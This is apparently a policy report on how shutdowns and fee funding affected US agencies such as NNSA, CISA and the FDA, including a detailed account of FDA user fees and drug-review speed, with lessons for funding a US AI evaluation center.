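The Department of Energy pays for much of its work with money that does not expire at the end of the year. Its policy is to use balances from earlier years to keep staff working and, once those run out, to continue only excepted work (Department of Energy, 2025). At the start of the 2025 shutdown, it expected to eventually furlough about 8,100 people and keep about 5,700 working.

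The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, reached that point in less than four weeks. It furloughed 1,400 employees and kept about 400 at work without pay, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 27, 2025* (2025). NNSA had never furloughed anyone in a shutdown before. The 2018–19 lapse did not affect it because Congress had already given the Energy Department a full year's money.

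About 150 of the furloughed employees worked in the NNSA offices for the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, and seven people stayed on at each site. Several Democrats asked in a letter why NNSA had not deemed more employees essential, "given the gravity of their duties". The agency is responsible for nuclear warheads and still excepted fewer than a quarter of the affected staff, so the US center can hardly count on its subject matter to keep most of its evaluators at work.

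The laboratories lasted longer. The government pays the contractors that run them large sums in advance, and a Los Alamos spokesperson said in late October that the lab had funds to keep operating. Research therefore continued while most of the federal employees in the offices responsible for it were furloughed. An evaluation body could similarly pay an outside laboratory in advance for a series of tests, but someone in government would still have to read the results and warn others about them.

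The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, planned to furlough about three quarters of its staff once its available money ran out. On November 13, 2025, it told contractors that it had "returned to normal operations" (NRC, 2025), which suggests that its money ran out before the shutdown ended. Reactor operators pay the commission fees, but in 2025 those fees did not guarantee that it could stay fully open.

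### The patent office and the immigration service

Shutdowns disrupted the Patent and Trademark Office least. The Commerce Department's 2018 plan kept patent and trademark processing going, and the fee-funded office stayed open through both long lapses. But during the 2025 lapse the department sent layoff notices to employees there, as it did at NIST, until a court put the notices on hold. Fees can pay an agency's employees during a lapse, but they do not stop a president's appointees from trying to dismiss those employees.

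The immigration service is a useful comparison because it runs some programs on fees and others on annual appropriations. During the 2025 shutdown, its ordinary casework continued on applicants' fees. E-Verify, the system employers use to check whether new hires may work in the United States, went offline because it relies on appropriations. Employers could not open new cases, and the government suspended the usual three-day deadline for doing so, Biometric Update reported.

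Fee-funded casework also depends on offices that fees do not fund. According to Milliken, the Labor Department office that certifies employers' need for foreign workers closed in October 2025, so some applicants were stuck at an earlier step even though the immigration service was open. An AI tester with its own income could face the same problem if it relied on intelligence agencies for classified threat information or on another department's computers.

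### CISA: one lapse after another

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks and essential services from attack, and it has no large fee income. Like NIST, it expected to keep about a third of its staff at work in October 2025. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the government paused security scans of federal systems and let the certificates that secure some .gov websites expire, according to TechTarget. Scanning and certificate renewal are small, routine tasks, but an attacker could have exploited the failure to do either.

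CISA is part of Homeland Security, so it had no annual appropriation during the 43 days in 2025 or the 76 days from February to April 2026. Those lapses covered more than half of the seven months from October to April, even without counting the short lapse around the start of February. An agency that reopens for a few weeks between closures can handle routine correspondence but can hardly plan a research program. Comparisons of single lapses miss this kind of damage.

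CISA is one of the agencies responsible for the classified cyber testing of AI that Trump ordered in June 2026. If Homeland Security alone lost its funding again, the US center could be open but missing CISA as a partner.

### Fees cannot replace any missing money

During the 2018–19 shutdown, many national parks stayed open with few staff, and trash piled up. The Interior Department told parks to use visitors' entrance fees to clean toilets and collect trash. In September 2019, GAO concluded that this was illegal because the department normally paid for those services from its annual appropriation and could not switch to fee money just because the appropriation had lapsed. GAO found that the department had violated both the rule that agencies must spend money only for its proper purpose and the Antideficiency Act. It added that it would consider any repetition a knowing and willful violation.

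The decision suggests that a reserve of fees could keep an AI evaluation body's company-funded testing going through a shutdown, but not the public-interest work that Congress funds. Suppose companies paid the US center to test their own models, while Congress paid it to assess Chinese models whose developers had never asked for a test. If the appropriation lapsed, the center could go on testing the companies' models, but on GAO's reasoning it could not simply use their fees to finish an assessment of DeepSeek.

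Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that fees may pay for all of the center's evaluations, but the provision would need to be in place before a lapse began.

### People who leave

A lapse can do lasting harm if employees decide not to come back. Agencies such as NASA have lost staff during previous shutdowns, according to Zhang. The losses caused by the 2025 lapse are harder to measure because the administration was already shrinking the workforce. The National Science Foundation's shutdown plan listed 340 departures through deferred resignation and early retirement, and NASA's listed 306 through deferred resignation. Those employees had agreed to leave before the lapse, so including them in its losses would exaggerate its effect.

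The layoff notices add to the uncertainty. An industry source who worked closely with the Commerce Department told Axios that many there expected contractors to replace technical staff permanently. Congress later cancelled the notices, but engineers who took other jobs in October may not have returned in November.

A shutdown probably harms the US center more than most agencies, because the center competes with AI companies for staff and may offer them only short appointments. An evaluator on a one-year appointment who is furloughed for six weeks loses more than a tenth of that year. A team of a few dozen also has more trouble covering for a few departures than a large agency does.

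### The position on December 6, 2026

The current stopgap funding expires at the end of December 11, and Congress returned from Thanksgiving with little time to replace it, CBS News reported in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* (2026). The White House has reportedly suggested a new stopgap until March 31, while some Democrats want one that ends in February. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, does not support forcing a shutdown. Four senators have said any deal must restrict spending on the war with Iran. Another stopgap seems most likely.

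If the talks fail, the lapse would be broader than those earlier in 2026. Congress has not finished any of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027, so NIST, the FDA and CISA would all lose their annual funding at once, as they did in 2025. The FDA would probably have to turn away new applications that require a fee again. The September stopgap also extended a law encouraging companies to share cyber threat information with the government, and that extension ends on December 11 too, according to DiMolfetta.

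The US center could be in a weaker position now than in October 2025, because the loan that may have paid for its exempt work at the time has since expired.

The table covers the 2025 lapse except where it gives another date.

| Body | Money | What continued | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Annual appropriation, plus money from another source in 2025 | Some activities on the other money | Work that depended on the appropriation |
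| Rest of NIST | Mostly annual appropriations | Laboratory accreditation, vulnerability database, chip research | Most research, face and iris tests, a cryptography workshop |
| FDA | Appropriations and company fees | Reviews of applications already filed, tobacco regulation, emergency work | New applications that needed a fee, most reviews of blood and antivenom |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Appropriations, operators' fees and a reserve | Work until the reserve ran out, then essential safety work | Under its plan, the work of about three quarters of its staff |
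| Patent office | Applicants' fees | Patent and trademark processing | No general closure, though some staff received layoff notices |
| CISA | Annual appropriations | Work by about a third of staff | Much routine work, including some security scans in 2018–19 |
| NNSA | Appropriations, with balances from earlier years | Normal work for under four weeks, then about 400 unpaid staff; contractor-run labs stayed open | Work of 1,400 federal employees |
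| Immigration service | Mostly applicants' fees | Ordinary casework | E-Verify, which used appropriations |
| National parks, 2018–19 | Appropriations and entrance fees | Cleaning and trash collection, paid from fees | Most other staffed services; GAO later found the use of fees illegal |

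## User fees at the Food and Drug Administration: how the system works

The fees that kept FDA reviewers working through the 2025 shutdown began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. To speed up reviews of new drugs, Congress let the agency charge the companies that submit them. In return, according to Law360's *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues on Upcoming Reforms* (2026), the FDA agreed to meet performance goals and maintain staffing levels. The act expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022.

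Later laws created similar fees for medical devices, generic drugs, biosimilars (near-copies of drugs made from living cells) and over-the-counter medicines. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists each program's base revenue for fiscal 2027, before inflation and other adjustments. The total is about $2.7 billion, more than half of it from prescription drugs.

### What the FDA promises

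The FDA's main promise is to decide applications quickly. It aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of filing. The target is six months for priority applications, which cover drugs that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. An application is filed when the FDA accepts it for full review, 60 days after the company submits it. A company can therefore usually expect an answer about a year after it submits a standard application, or eight months after a priority one.

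The FDA can meet a review deadline by refusing an application as well as by approving it. When it cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems, which stops the review clock. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), by the law firm Akin, likewise says that the program does not presuppose any outcome for an application. The evidence on safety addresses the separate question of whether deadlines influence decisions in practice.

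The goals are in a "commitment letter" that accompanies each renewal of the law and also sets timelines for meetings with companies and dates for new guidance. The FDA refunds 75 percent of the application fee if it refuses to file an application or the company withdraws it before filing, but it refunds nothing if a decision is late. The agency must report its performance every year, however, so companies can bring up a poor record when they negotiate the next renewal.

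### How the FDA sets the fees

Companies pay two kinds of fee for prescription drugs. The application fee is due when a company submits a new drug for review. For fiscal 2027 it is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. The program fee is $416,857 a year for each approved product. Each strength of a drug counts as a product, but a company pays for no more than five products under one approved application.

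The FDA derives these amounts from a total, which it calculates in *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It started with a base of $1,434.4 million set by law. It then added $72.2 million for inflation, $4.0 million for hiring and keeping staff, $4.9 million for new posts agreed in the 2022 renewal and $40.6 million for other costs of that agreement. It could also have added money for a heavier workload, but decided this was unnecessary. The total was $1,556.0 million.

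The law then splits the total, with 20 percent coming from application fees and 80 percent from program fees. The FDA divides each part by the number of payers it expects:

- Application fee: $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 applications = $4,682,003
- Program fee: $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 products = $442,213

The odd number of applications is an average over ten years, in which an application without clinical data counts as half.

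Because the fee total is set first, approving one more drug does not increase the FDA's budget. The new product will owe the yearly fee, but in the next calculation the agency will divide the same total among more products, so each product's fee will fall slightly. The FDA also keeps the application fee whether it approves or rejects the drug. The formula therefore avoids giving the agency a direct financial reason to approve drugs, as a payment for each approval would.

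The formula also limits how much revenue the FDA loses if a single company doesn't apply. One full application fee was about 0.3 percent of the 2026 total. In fiscal 2024, application fees were 25 percent below the estimate, but program fees were 6 percent above it, and the FDA collected almost exactly what it had planned, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The report describes the charges as "not a fee for service", since the agency pools the money and can spend it on any permitted part of drug review. The yearly program fee in particular works much like a levy.

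This protects the FDA from pressure by a single firm, but not by the industry as a whole, which pays all of the fees and negotiates their terms collectively.

Rates can still jump from year to year, especially in a small program. The yearly fee for a factory that makes over-the-counter medicines rose from $19,188 in 2026 to $47,891 in 2027, although the program's base revenue grew by only 11.5 percent. The rest of the increase must have come from other adjustments or fewer expected payers. A fee on AI developers would also have few payers, so the others' fees could change noticeably if two companies merged or one left.

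### Who does not pay

A small business can ask for a waiver of the fee for its first drug application. The FDA can also waive or reduce fees to protect public health, or when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee unless the company also wants to sell them for a more common condition.

Because of these exceptions, the FDA collected no fee on the equivalent of 51 full applications in fiscal 2025, while it collected fees on the equivalent of 68. Of the 51, 39 were for rare-disease drugs and 10 came from small businesses. In 2023, the agency collected no fee on more than half of applications.

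Large companies with many products on the market pay for much of the FDA's review of small companies' drugs. This is fairly easy for the large companies to accept, since some of them will later buy the small ones or license their products. It also means that a new company can get a drug reviewed without having $4.6 million available. But it makes the agency's income depend more heavily on established firms.

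### Three conditions on the money

The FDA must meet three conditions each year to collect and spend prescription drug fees. Congress set them to guard against the temptation to cut its own funding for the agency once companies were paying fees.

The first requires the FDA's total appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, to be at least as large as in fiscal 1997, after adjusting for inflation. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $1,593.7 million and Congress provided $3,522.2 million. If Congress provided less than the minimum, the FDA would have to refund that year's fees.

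The second is that appropriations acts must authorize the amount of fees the agency may collect and spend. This is why the FDA could not accept new fee-paying applications during the 2025 shutdown. Program fees are due on October 1 or the first business day after Congress enacts an appropriation that covers them, whichever is later, so the 2025 lapse delayed the due date for four-fifths of the year's planned drug fees until mid-November.

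The FDA has also lost the use of some fees because of this condition. In seven of the years between 1998 and 2009, it collected more than the appropriations acts had specified, for a total excess of $78.9 million. Congress later changed the wording so that any excess would count as appropriated, but the change did not cover the earlier money, which the FDA still holds and cannot spend.

Under the third condition, the FDA must spend a minimum amount of public money specifically on drug review. The minimum is the $148.0 million it spent in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices had since risen by a factor of 1.94, so the minimum for 2025 was $287.6 million. The agency spent $399.0 million that year.

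The first and third conditions leave Congress a good deal of room to cut public funding. On the 2025 figures, it could have cut the FDA's overall appropriation by more than half, or public spending on drug review by 28 percent, without putting the fees at risk. The minimums also require only that public money stay at its 1997 level in real terms, while fees have grown much faster. The FDA collected $329 million in fees in the first five years of the program combined, and $1,458 million in fiscal 2025 alone. The conditions have kept public money in the program, but it is now the smaller part.

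The conditions give drug companies a reason to defend the FDA's appropriation, since a deep enough cut would also stop the reviews they pay for. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reminded the FDA that fees "by statute cannot replace" appropriations (*U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, 2026).

User fees add to the FDA's appropriations, but the agency still depends on Congress, which sets the yearly limit on fees, provides the rest of the money and can let the law that authorizes the fees expire. An evaluation body that copied this model would get a larger budget but would still need an appropriation every year.

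### What fees may pay for

The law also lists the work that drug fees can support, including reviewing human trial plans and drug applications, meeting with companies, writing guidance on the review process, inspecting factories for a pending application, and tracking the safety of drugs already on sale. The list leaves out advertising review once a drug is on the market, most enforcement after approval, and inspections unrelated to an application. The program also excludes whole blood and blood components for transfusion.

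FDA staff record how they spend their time so that the agency can use fees to pay only for hours spent on permitted work. This takes effort, but without the records the agency could not show that it spent companies' money only on that work.

The list of activities that user fees can fund has grown over the years, and its limits affect which staff the agency can easily hire. Managers have a steady source of money for extra drug reviewers, but they have to persuade Congress to fund more inspectors for factories not named in any application.

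The law requires the FDA to plan for a carryover balance that covers at least 10 weeks of operations, and to lower the next year's fees if the balance covers more than 14 weeks. At the end of fiscal 2025 the available reserve was $335.1 million, or about 11.5 weeks of operations. That was enough for the 43-day shutdown that began the next day. A funding lapse as long as the Department of Homeland Security's in 2026, which lasted 76 days, would have used nearly all of it.

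The 2025 fee calculation included money for four extra reviewer posts at the FDA's main drug center to handle a growing workload, but the center had filled only one of them by the end of the year. Drug fee spending fell slightly in 2025 even though collections rose, and the difference went into the reserve.

### Medical devices

Congress extended user fees to medical devices in 2002. As with drugs, companies pay when they submit a product, and the FDA agrees to goals for its reviews. By September 2025 the agency had met or was on track to meet 46 of its 48 device goals for fiscal 2023 to 2025, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

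Submission fees are much lower for devices than for drugs. A full application, which the riskiest devices need, costs $636,732 in fiscal 2027, about a seventh of the fee for a drug application. Most new devices take a shorter route called a 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That costs $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business. The discount matters because small businesses submitted 51 percent of the 4,151 510(k)s that the FDA counted in 2025.

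Device companies also pay $13,785 a year for each establishment they register, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* fee page. About 30,000 establishments were registered in 2025, and most must pay. If that number holds, the charge could raise around $400 million. The 510(k) fees would raise less than $120 million even if every company paid the full rate. As with drugs, most of the money probably comes from a yearly charge for operating in the industry.

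A device company can take some 510(k) submissions to an outside reviewer accredited by the FDA, and it then pays the reviewer instead of paying the FDA a submission fee. This saves the agency some routine work, but because the company chooses and pays its own reviewer, it creates a direct financial tie that pooled fees avoid. The main protection is that the reviewer only makes a recommendation and the FDA makes the final decision. The draft Great American AI Act, which would have the US center license outside auditors of AI developers, raises the same problem, and the center would need staff able to check the auditors' work.

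### How much of the budget comes from fees

Fees paid for 77 percent of the $1,758.6 million that the FDA spent on prescription drug review in fiscal 2025, and appropriations paid for the rest. Together they funded 5,153 staff-years of work. The fee share has been between 74 and 78 percent since 2021.

Device companies pay a smaller share than drug companies. Under the law that governs device fees, Congress must keep the appropriation for devices and radiological health within 1 percent of $398.6 million, adjusted for inflation, according to the FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*. The minimum for drug review is lower, at $287.6 million, although that program collects far more in fees. If Congress provided only the device minimum, base fee revenue for 2026 or 2027 would make up 48 to 51 percent of the total. The share will be lower if Congress provides more.

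| | Company fees | Public money | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug review, fiscal 2025 | $1,359.7M | $399.0M | 77% |
| Devices, estimate from 2026 and 2027 base fees | $366.5M to $418.3M | At least $394.6M before inflation | About half |
| FDA as a whole, 2025 | | | About half |

The first two rows measure slightly different things. The drug figures cover only the review process as the law defines it, while the device appropriation also pays for work outside review. The last row comes from RAPS, which reported in 2025 that fee programs, including tobacco fees, provide about half of the FDA's annual budget.

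Company fees provide about half of the FDA's budget, but the share is higher for new-drug review. It is lower for much of the agency's other work, such as most food safety, which has little fee income.

### Renewal every five years

The FDA starts preparing for each renewal about two years before the law expires. It holds a public meeting, negotiates with industry associations, and consults patient and consumer groups separately. This process produces a commitment letter and proposed changes to the law, which the agency must send to Congress by January 15 of the year the law expires.

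For the current round of negotiations, the log on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than 50 meetings with the drug industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, but only three with patient and consumer groups. The industry meetings were in working groups on topics such as finance, manufacturing and safety after approval. Eight FDA officials and 14 industry representatives, some from Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Vertex, attended the final negotiating session in May, according to minutes from the FDA (2026).

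Patient and consumer groups saw the proposed agreement in April, when it was nearly complete. They raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026). At a later meeting, they learned that negotiations had closed and asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. According to the FDA's minutes, staff said only that they would consider it.

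Negotiating user fees with drug companies can be defended. The companies pay the fees, know where reviews are delayed, and bargain over deadlines and procedures rather than particular drugs. Other groups can comment publicly before the package goes to Congress, which can rewrite it. But the people who negotiate with the agency over its priorities mostly come from the firms it regulates, and an official who wanted to spend more on work that companies dislike would have to win their agreement or bypass them.

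The deadline strengthens the negotiated package. Fees pay most of the cost of drug review, so if Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would have to start laying off reviewers once its reserve ran low. Members who dislike a provision have to weigh their objection against the risk of layoffs.

In 2022 Congress nearly let the user fee programs lapse. The FDA and device companies reached their agreement on March 9, nearly two months after the deadline for sending it to Congress, according to Medtech Insight's *Pop The Champagne*. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms*, reported that lawmakers agreed on a renewal only four days before the programs were due to expire. Democrats gave up several other measures to get it, including a reform of how the FDA regulates diagnostic tests, and Congress attached the renewal to a stopgap funding law.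 By then the prospect of a lapse had hurt morale and made hiring harder, according to Drug Topics' *User fees reauthorized for FDA*. Like Canada's five-year grant to its AI institute, the user fee programs are most vulnerable when their term ends.

### The renewal due by September 2027

The current drug and device fee laws expire on September 30, 2027. The next ones would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032.

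For drugs, the FDA published its proposed commitment letter in August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until October 16. It must now review the comments and send the package to Congress by January 15, 2027. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the review goals for new drugs would stay the same. The two main drug industry associations, PhRMA and BIO, support the agreement.

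The agreement would change the program's funding more than its goals. Akin calculates that it would lower the program's base revenue by a net $48.3 million, mostly because of savings on administration. The FDA could cut fees again from 2030 if an outside assessment finds that the program has become more efficient. The agreement would also lower the maximum reserve, which could leave the program with less money to draw on in a long shutdown. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested lower drug fees when the talks opened in 2025.

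Another provision would set aside enough money to restore drug-review staffing to its fiscal 2025 level, and the FDA could spend it only on hiring and keeping reviewers. Companies have an interest in this restriction after the job cuts of 2025, because without it they might keep paying the same fees while the administration left posts empty.

The administration has also used the renewal to advance its industrial policy. A company would pay half the application fee if its data included at least one early-stage human trial in the United States that began after October 1, 2027. Only companies based in the United States could get the small-business waiver. Any renewal gives the president's appointees an opportunity to add such terms, because the health department and the White House budget office both have to clear the package.

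The device agreement has reached a similar stage. FDA officials said it would focus on more consistent reviews and domestic priorities instead of shorter timelines, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. At a public meeting in August, industry leaders broadly supported it, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on the safety of devices already in use, MedTech Dive reported. Foreign firms would face higher costs.

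The package will go to a new Congress, controlled by Democrats after the November 2026 elections. A senior FDA official does not expect the result to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects the new majority to defend the agency's normal procedures more firmly, but thinks the drug industry will have to help get the bill passed. The FDA's authority to charge fees and its fiscal 2027 appropriations both end on September 30, 2027, so if Congress falls behind on both bills, the agency could lose both at once.

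## What user fees did to the speed of review

In the late 1980s the FDA took 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), a research review by ASPE, the US health department's planning office. The backlog included treatments for AIDS and heart failure, so patient groups joined drug companies in asking for faster decisions. In fiscal 2025 the median time from submission to approval was 12 months for a standard application and eight months for a priority one. Reviews clearly got faster after companies began to pay, but it is much harder to tell how much of the change the fees caused, and which part of the arrangement another body would have to copy to get the same result.

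### Review times from 1993 to 2025

The table gives the median number of months between a company's submission and the FDA's approval. If the FDA turned a drug down at first and approved it later, the figure includes the time the company spent fixing the problems.

| Year | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| 1995 | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| 1997 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| 2000 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
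| 2005 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| 2010 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 2015 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| 2023 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 2025 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The figures up to 2015 are for calendar years and come from FDA's *CDER Approval Times for Priority and Standard NDAs and BLAs*. Later figures are for fiscal years and come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025, which marks the last three years as estimates.

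Almost all of the improvement came by 2000. Since then the medians have moved up and down without a trend, and some of the jumps have simple explanations. The priority median reached 19.1 months in 2002, when the FDA approved only 11 priority drugs. The 15-month median for standard drugs in 2023 partly reflects the rules for setting due dates. GAO explained in 2020 that the FDA allows two extra months for a drug with a new active ingredient and can add three more if the company submits a major amendment during the review. These extensions can raise the standard ten months to 15.

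Approval times for drugs with new active ingredients improved less than the table suggests. The median for standard reviews fell from 27.2 months in 1993 to 13.4 in 1998, but rose again to 19.9 by 2000, according to FDA's *CDER Approval Times for Priority and Standard NMEs and New BLAs*. Each median covers fewer than 20 drugs, so a few slow cases can change it a lot. Still, these figures suggest that the quickest gains came from applications for new versions of familiar drugs.

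### Reviews were already getting faster

Congress passed the fee law in October 1992. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) examined all 905 applications that companies submitted from 1987 to 1994, including those the FDA never approved. Approval took an average of 33 months for drugs submitted in 1987 and 19 months for those submitted in 1992.

The FDA's own statistics had hidden this improvement because they grouped drugs by the year of approval. Grouped that way, the average rose from 29.0 months in 1987 to 33.1 in 1993, so reviews seemed to be getting slower. The FDA was clearing a backlog, and each old application it approved raised the average for that year. Grouping drugs by the year of submission removes this effect. The 1993 figures in the table include some of the backlog, so they exaggerate how slow the FDA was with new applications when the fees began.

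GAO's averages are hard to compare across years because GAO stopped counting in May 1995. By then, applications from 1987 had been given eight years to win approval and those from 1992 less than three and a half. The share of applications approved within 24 months avoids this problem, and it rose from 23 percent for 1987 submissions to 31 percent for 1989 submissions. Fees cannot explain that rise, because the last of those 24-month periods ended in December 1991, before fees began.

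GAO also checked the older applications against the deadlines in the new law. The FDA would have met them for 72 percent of its actions on 1987 submissions and 62 percent on 1992 submissions, so total time fell even though the agency would not have met the deadlines more often. FDA officials called the comparison unfair because before 1992 a letter about an application's problems might cover only part of the application, whereas the law required a complete list. GAO did not investigate why reviews had sped up.

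### How much of the change was due to the fees

Simple comparisons of the years before and after the law count the whole gain in speed as its effect. Cantor (1997), in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, a Congressional Research Service report, found that review and approval took a third less time after 1993. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, described a 50 percent increase in speed, which is about the same change measured as speed instead of time.

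Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, tried to separate the effect of user fees from the improvement that would have happened anyway. They estimated how approval time changed with filing date for 662 approved drugs, nearly all filed between late 1979 and 2002, controlling for disease area, priority status and other factors. Approval times were falling by about 1.7 percent a year before the first fee law. They fell by a further 7.6 percent a year under that law, and by a further 3.6 percent a year under its 1997 renewal.

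From these rates they calculated that, without fees, average approval time would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. With fees it dropped to 14.2, so they credited the law with about 62 percent of the improvement, most of it before 1997. They found no appreciable effect on the years companies spend testing a drug before applying for approval.

This is a careful estimate, but it depends heavily on the 1.7 percent baseline, and so on the years chosen to calculate it. No group of drugs went through the same agency in the 1990s without fees, so the calculation counts any improvement beyond the old trend as an effect of the law, whatever its cause. GAO's averages suggest a much steeper trend just before the law. Between the 1987 and 1990 submissions, approval time fell by about 9 percent a year, roughly the total rate that Berndt and colleagues found under the first fee law.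 That pace probably would not have continued, since the easiest improvements come first, but if it had lasted until 2002, approval would have taken less than nine months without any fees.

The trend also changed when the researchers allowed for periods when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner. In one version, approval times were rising before the law and the law's effect looked larger. The researchers called these results fragile. One of the four, Tomas Philipson, was on leave at the FDA as an economic adviser to the commissioner while they did the work, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

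Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined whether the source of funding for FDA reviewers affected review times, using 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Funding was purely public for about the first 15 years and mixed for the next eight. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to affect review times much more than its source did.

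At that rate, about 190 extra people would account for the 6.2 months that Berndt and colleagues credited to the law. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of drugs. The rate also cannot hold indefinitely, since another 430 people would cut a 14-month review to zero. Staff numbers may also have risen when Congress was pressing the FDA to hurry, in which case the pressure caused some of the effect. Still, the finding is encouraging for a body that wants to work faster without taking companies' money. It covers only speed, though, and the source of the money could still affect decisions.

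Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 additional years of life, according to ASPE. They compared this with about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. They also estimated that manufacturers gained $7 billion to $11 billion from faster review.

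A working-paper version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, called the 56,000 "an extreme upper bound". That is fair in one respect, because the figure attributes to the law harm from drugs that the FDA might also have approved after a slower review. But it could be too low because it omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market and relies on side-effect reports, although many side effects go unreported. Underestimating the deaths from one very widely used drug could change the balance of benefits and harms. The benefits are also uncertain, and would be smaller if the law sped up approvals by fewer months than assumed. ASPE suggested updating the research, some of which was 20 years old.

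All three studies have difficulty separating the effects of the extra staff, the dedicated money and the deadlines, because these arrived together. The industry association BIO (2026) recalls that companies supported reasonable fees only as part of a bargain that also included the deadlines. A study of the law as a whole can at best measure the combined effect of these changes. Carpenter and colleagues got furthest in separating them because staff numbers had also changed in the years before the bargain.

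### What a deadline does to the timing of decisions

The FDA's median review times are some of the clearest evidence about deadlines. The goal for priority drugs was six months, and from 2000 to 2012 the median review time for these drugs was exactly 6.0 months in nine of the 13 years.

From October 2012, the FDA started the review clock for drugs with new active ingredients 60 days later, after its initial check of the application. Median review time for all priority drugs was 6.2 months in 2013 and 8.0 in each of the next three years. Their median total approval time, which includes any delay by the company, was also 8.0 months in seven of the ten fiscal years from 2016 to 2025. The simplest explanation is that decisions moved with the due date, since drugs had not become harder to review. The new system also added some meetings and other communication with companies, which may have used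 part of the time. Silverman (2026), in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*, reported that the 2025 medians again matched the goals.

The median would hardly land on the same figure year after year unless many decisions came on or just before the due date, though it cannot show how many come in the last few days. A decision made two months early counts the same as one made on the last day, so a manager with several open applications will put people on the one due soonest. The reviewers of the others use the time they have. As the date approaches, the team has to approve the drug, send the company a list of problems, or, if the company has submitted a major amendment, take the extra three months. Whether this pressure makes decisions worse is a question about safety rather than speed.

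Deadlines therefore help most with the applications that would otherwise have waited longest. Among approved drugs in GAO's study, the slowest took 96 months. But a deadline for a decision does not guarantee approval by that date. Berndt and colleagues found that the FDA approved only 14 percent of standard drugs within 12 months under the first fee law, although it was generally meeting its goals. For the slowest tenth, approval took 42 months or more. The FDA had answered these companies on time, but often to say that the application needed more work.

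An agency may put off work that has weaker deadlines. For applications submitted in fiscal 2022, when the pandemic was still taking up staff, the FDA met all 12 of its goals for finishing reviews but only seven of 20 for meetings and other procedures, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023. The same happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the FDA met its 90 percent goal for original priority and standard applications but scheduled one common type of meeting with companies on time in only 83 percent of cases.

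Something similar may explain why the FDA's staff losses in 2025 did not lengthen reviews. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, from the newsletter of the consultancy The FDA Group, found that most approvals still came within the usual six to ten months. Carpenter and colleagues' estimate implies that a large loss of reviewers should have slowed the agency down. But many of the lost jobs were not funded by fees, and managers had good reason to protect work that had a published target. Any slowdown may also take more than a year to appear.

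### Medical devices

There is much less evidence about devices, whose fees began in 2002. The studies of review times that ASPE collected all concern drugs, and ASPE suggested that research on device fees might provide new insights. A reliable estimate of the fees' effect would need review times from before and after 2002, divided into time at the agency and time waiting for the company. GAO did this for drugs and found that companies accounted for about a fifth of the time to approval, and that both parts had become shorter.

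The FDA's recent record of meeting nearly all its device goals cannot replace such a study, because it shows only that the agency kept to a schedule it had negotiated. Missed goals would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how demanding they were. A five-year agreement can also underestimate demand. The device agreement for fiscal 2018 to 2022 paid for about 2,350 early consultations a year, in which companies ask for advice before submitting a device, but in some years the FDA received requests for up to 1,000 more. An AI evaluation body with a fixed five-year income could fall behind in the same way if developers released models faster than anyone had planned.

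### Staff, steady money and deadlines

An evaluation body could copy each part of the FDA's bargain without the others.

The evidence is strongest for extra staff, and a legislature can fund them from taxes. But more staff might not shorten the wait for results at the US center. If a developer offers access for 30 days before release, a larger team would use those 30 days to run more tests instead of finishing in 15. It could also test several models at once, which would matter when companies release them in the same month. More staff cannot speed up work that depends on the company, such as fixing a fault or providing a version of the model without safeguards.

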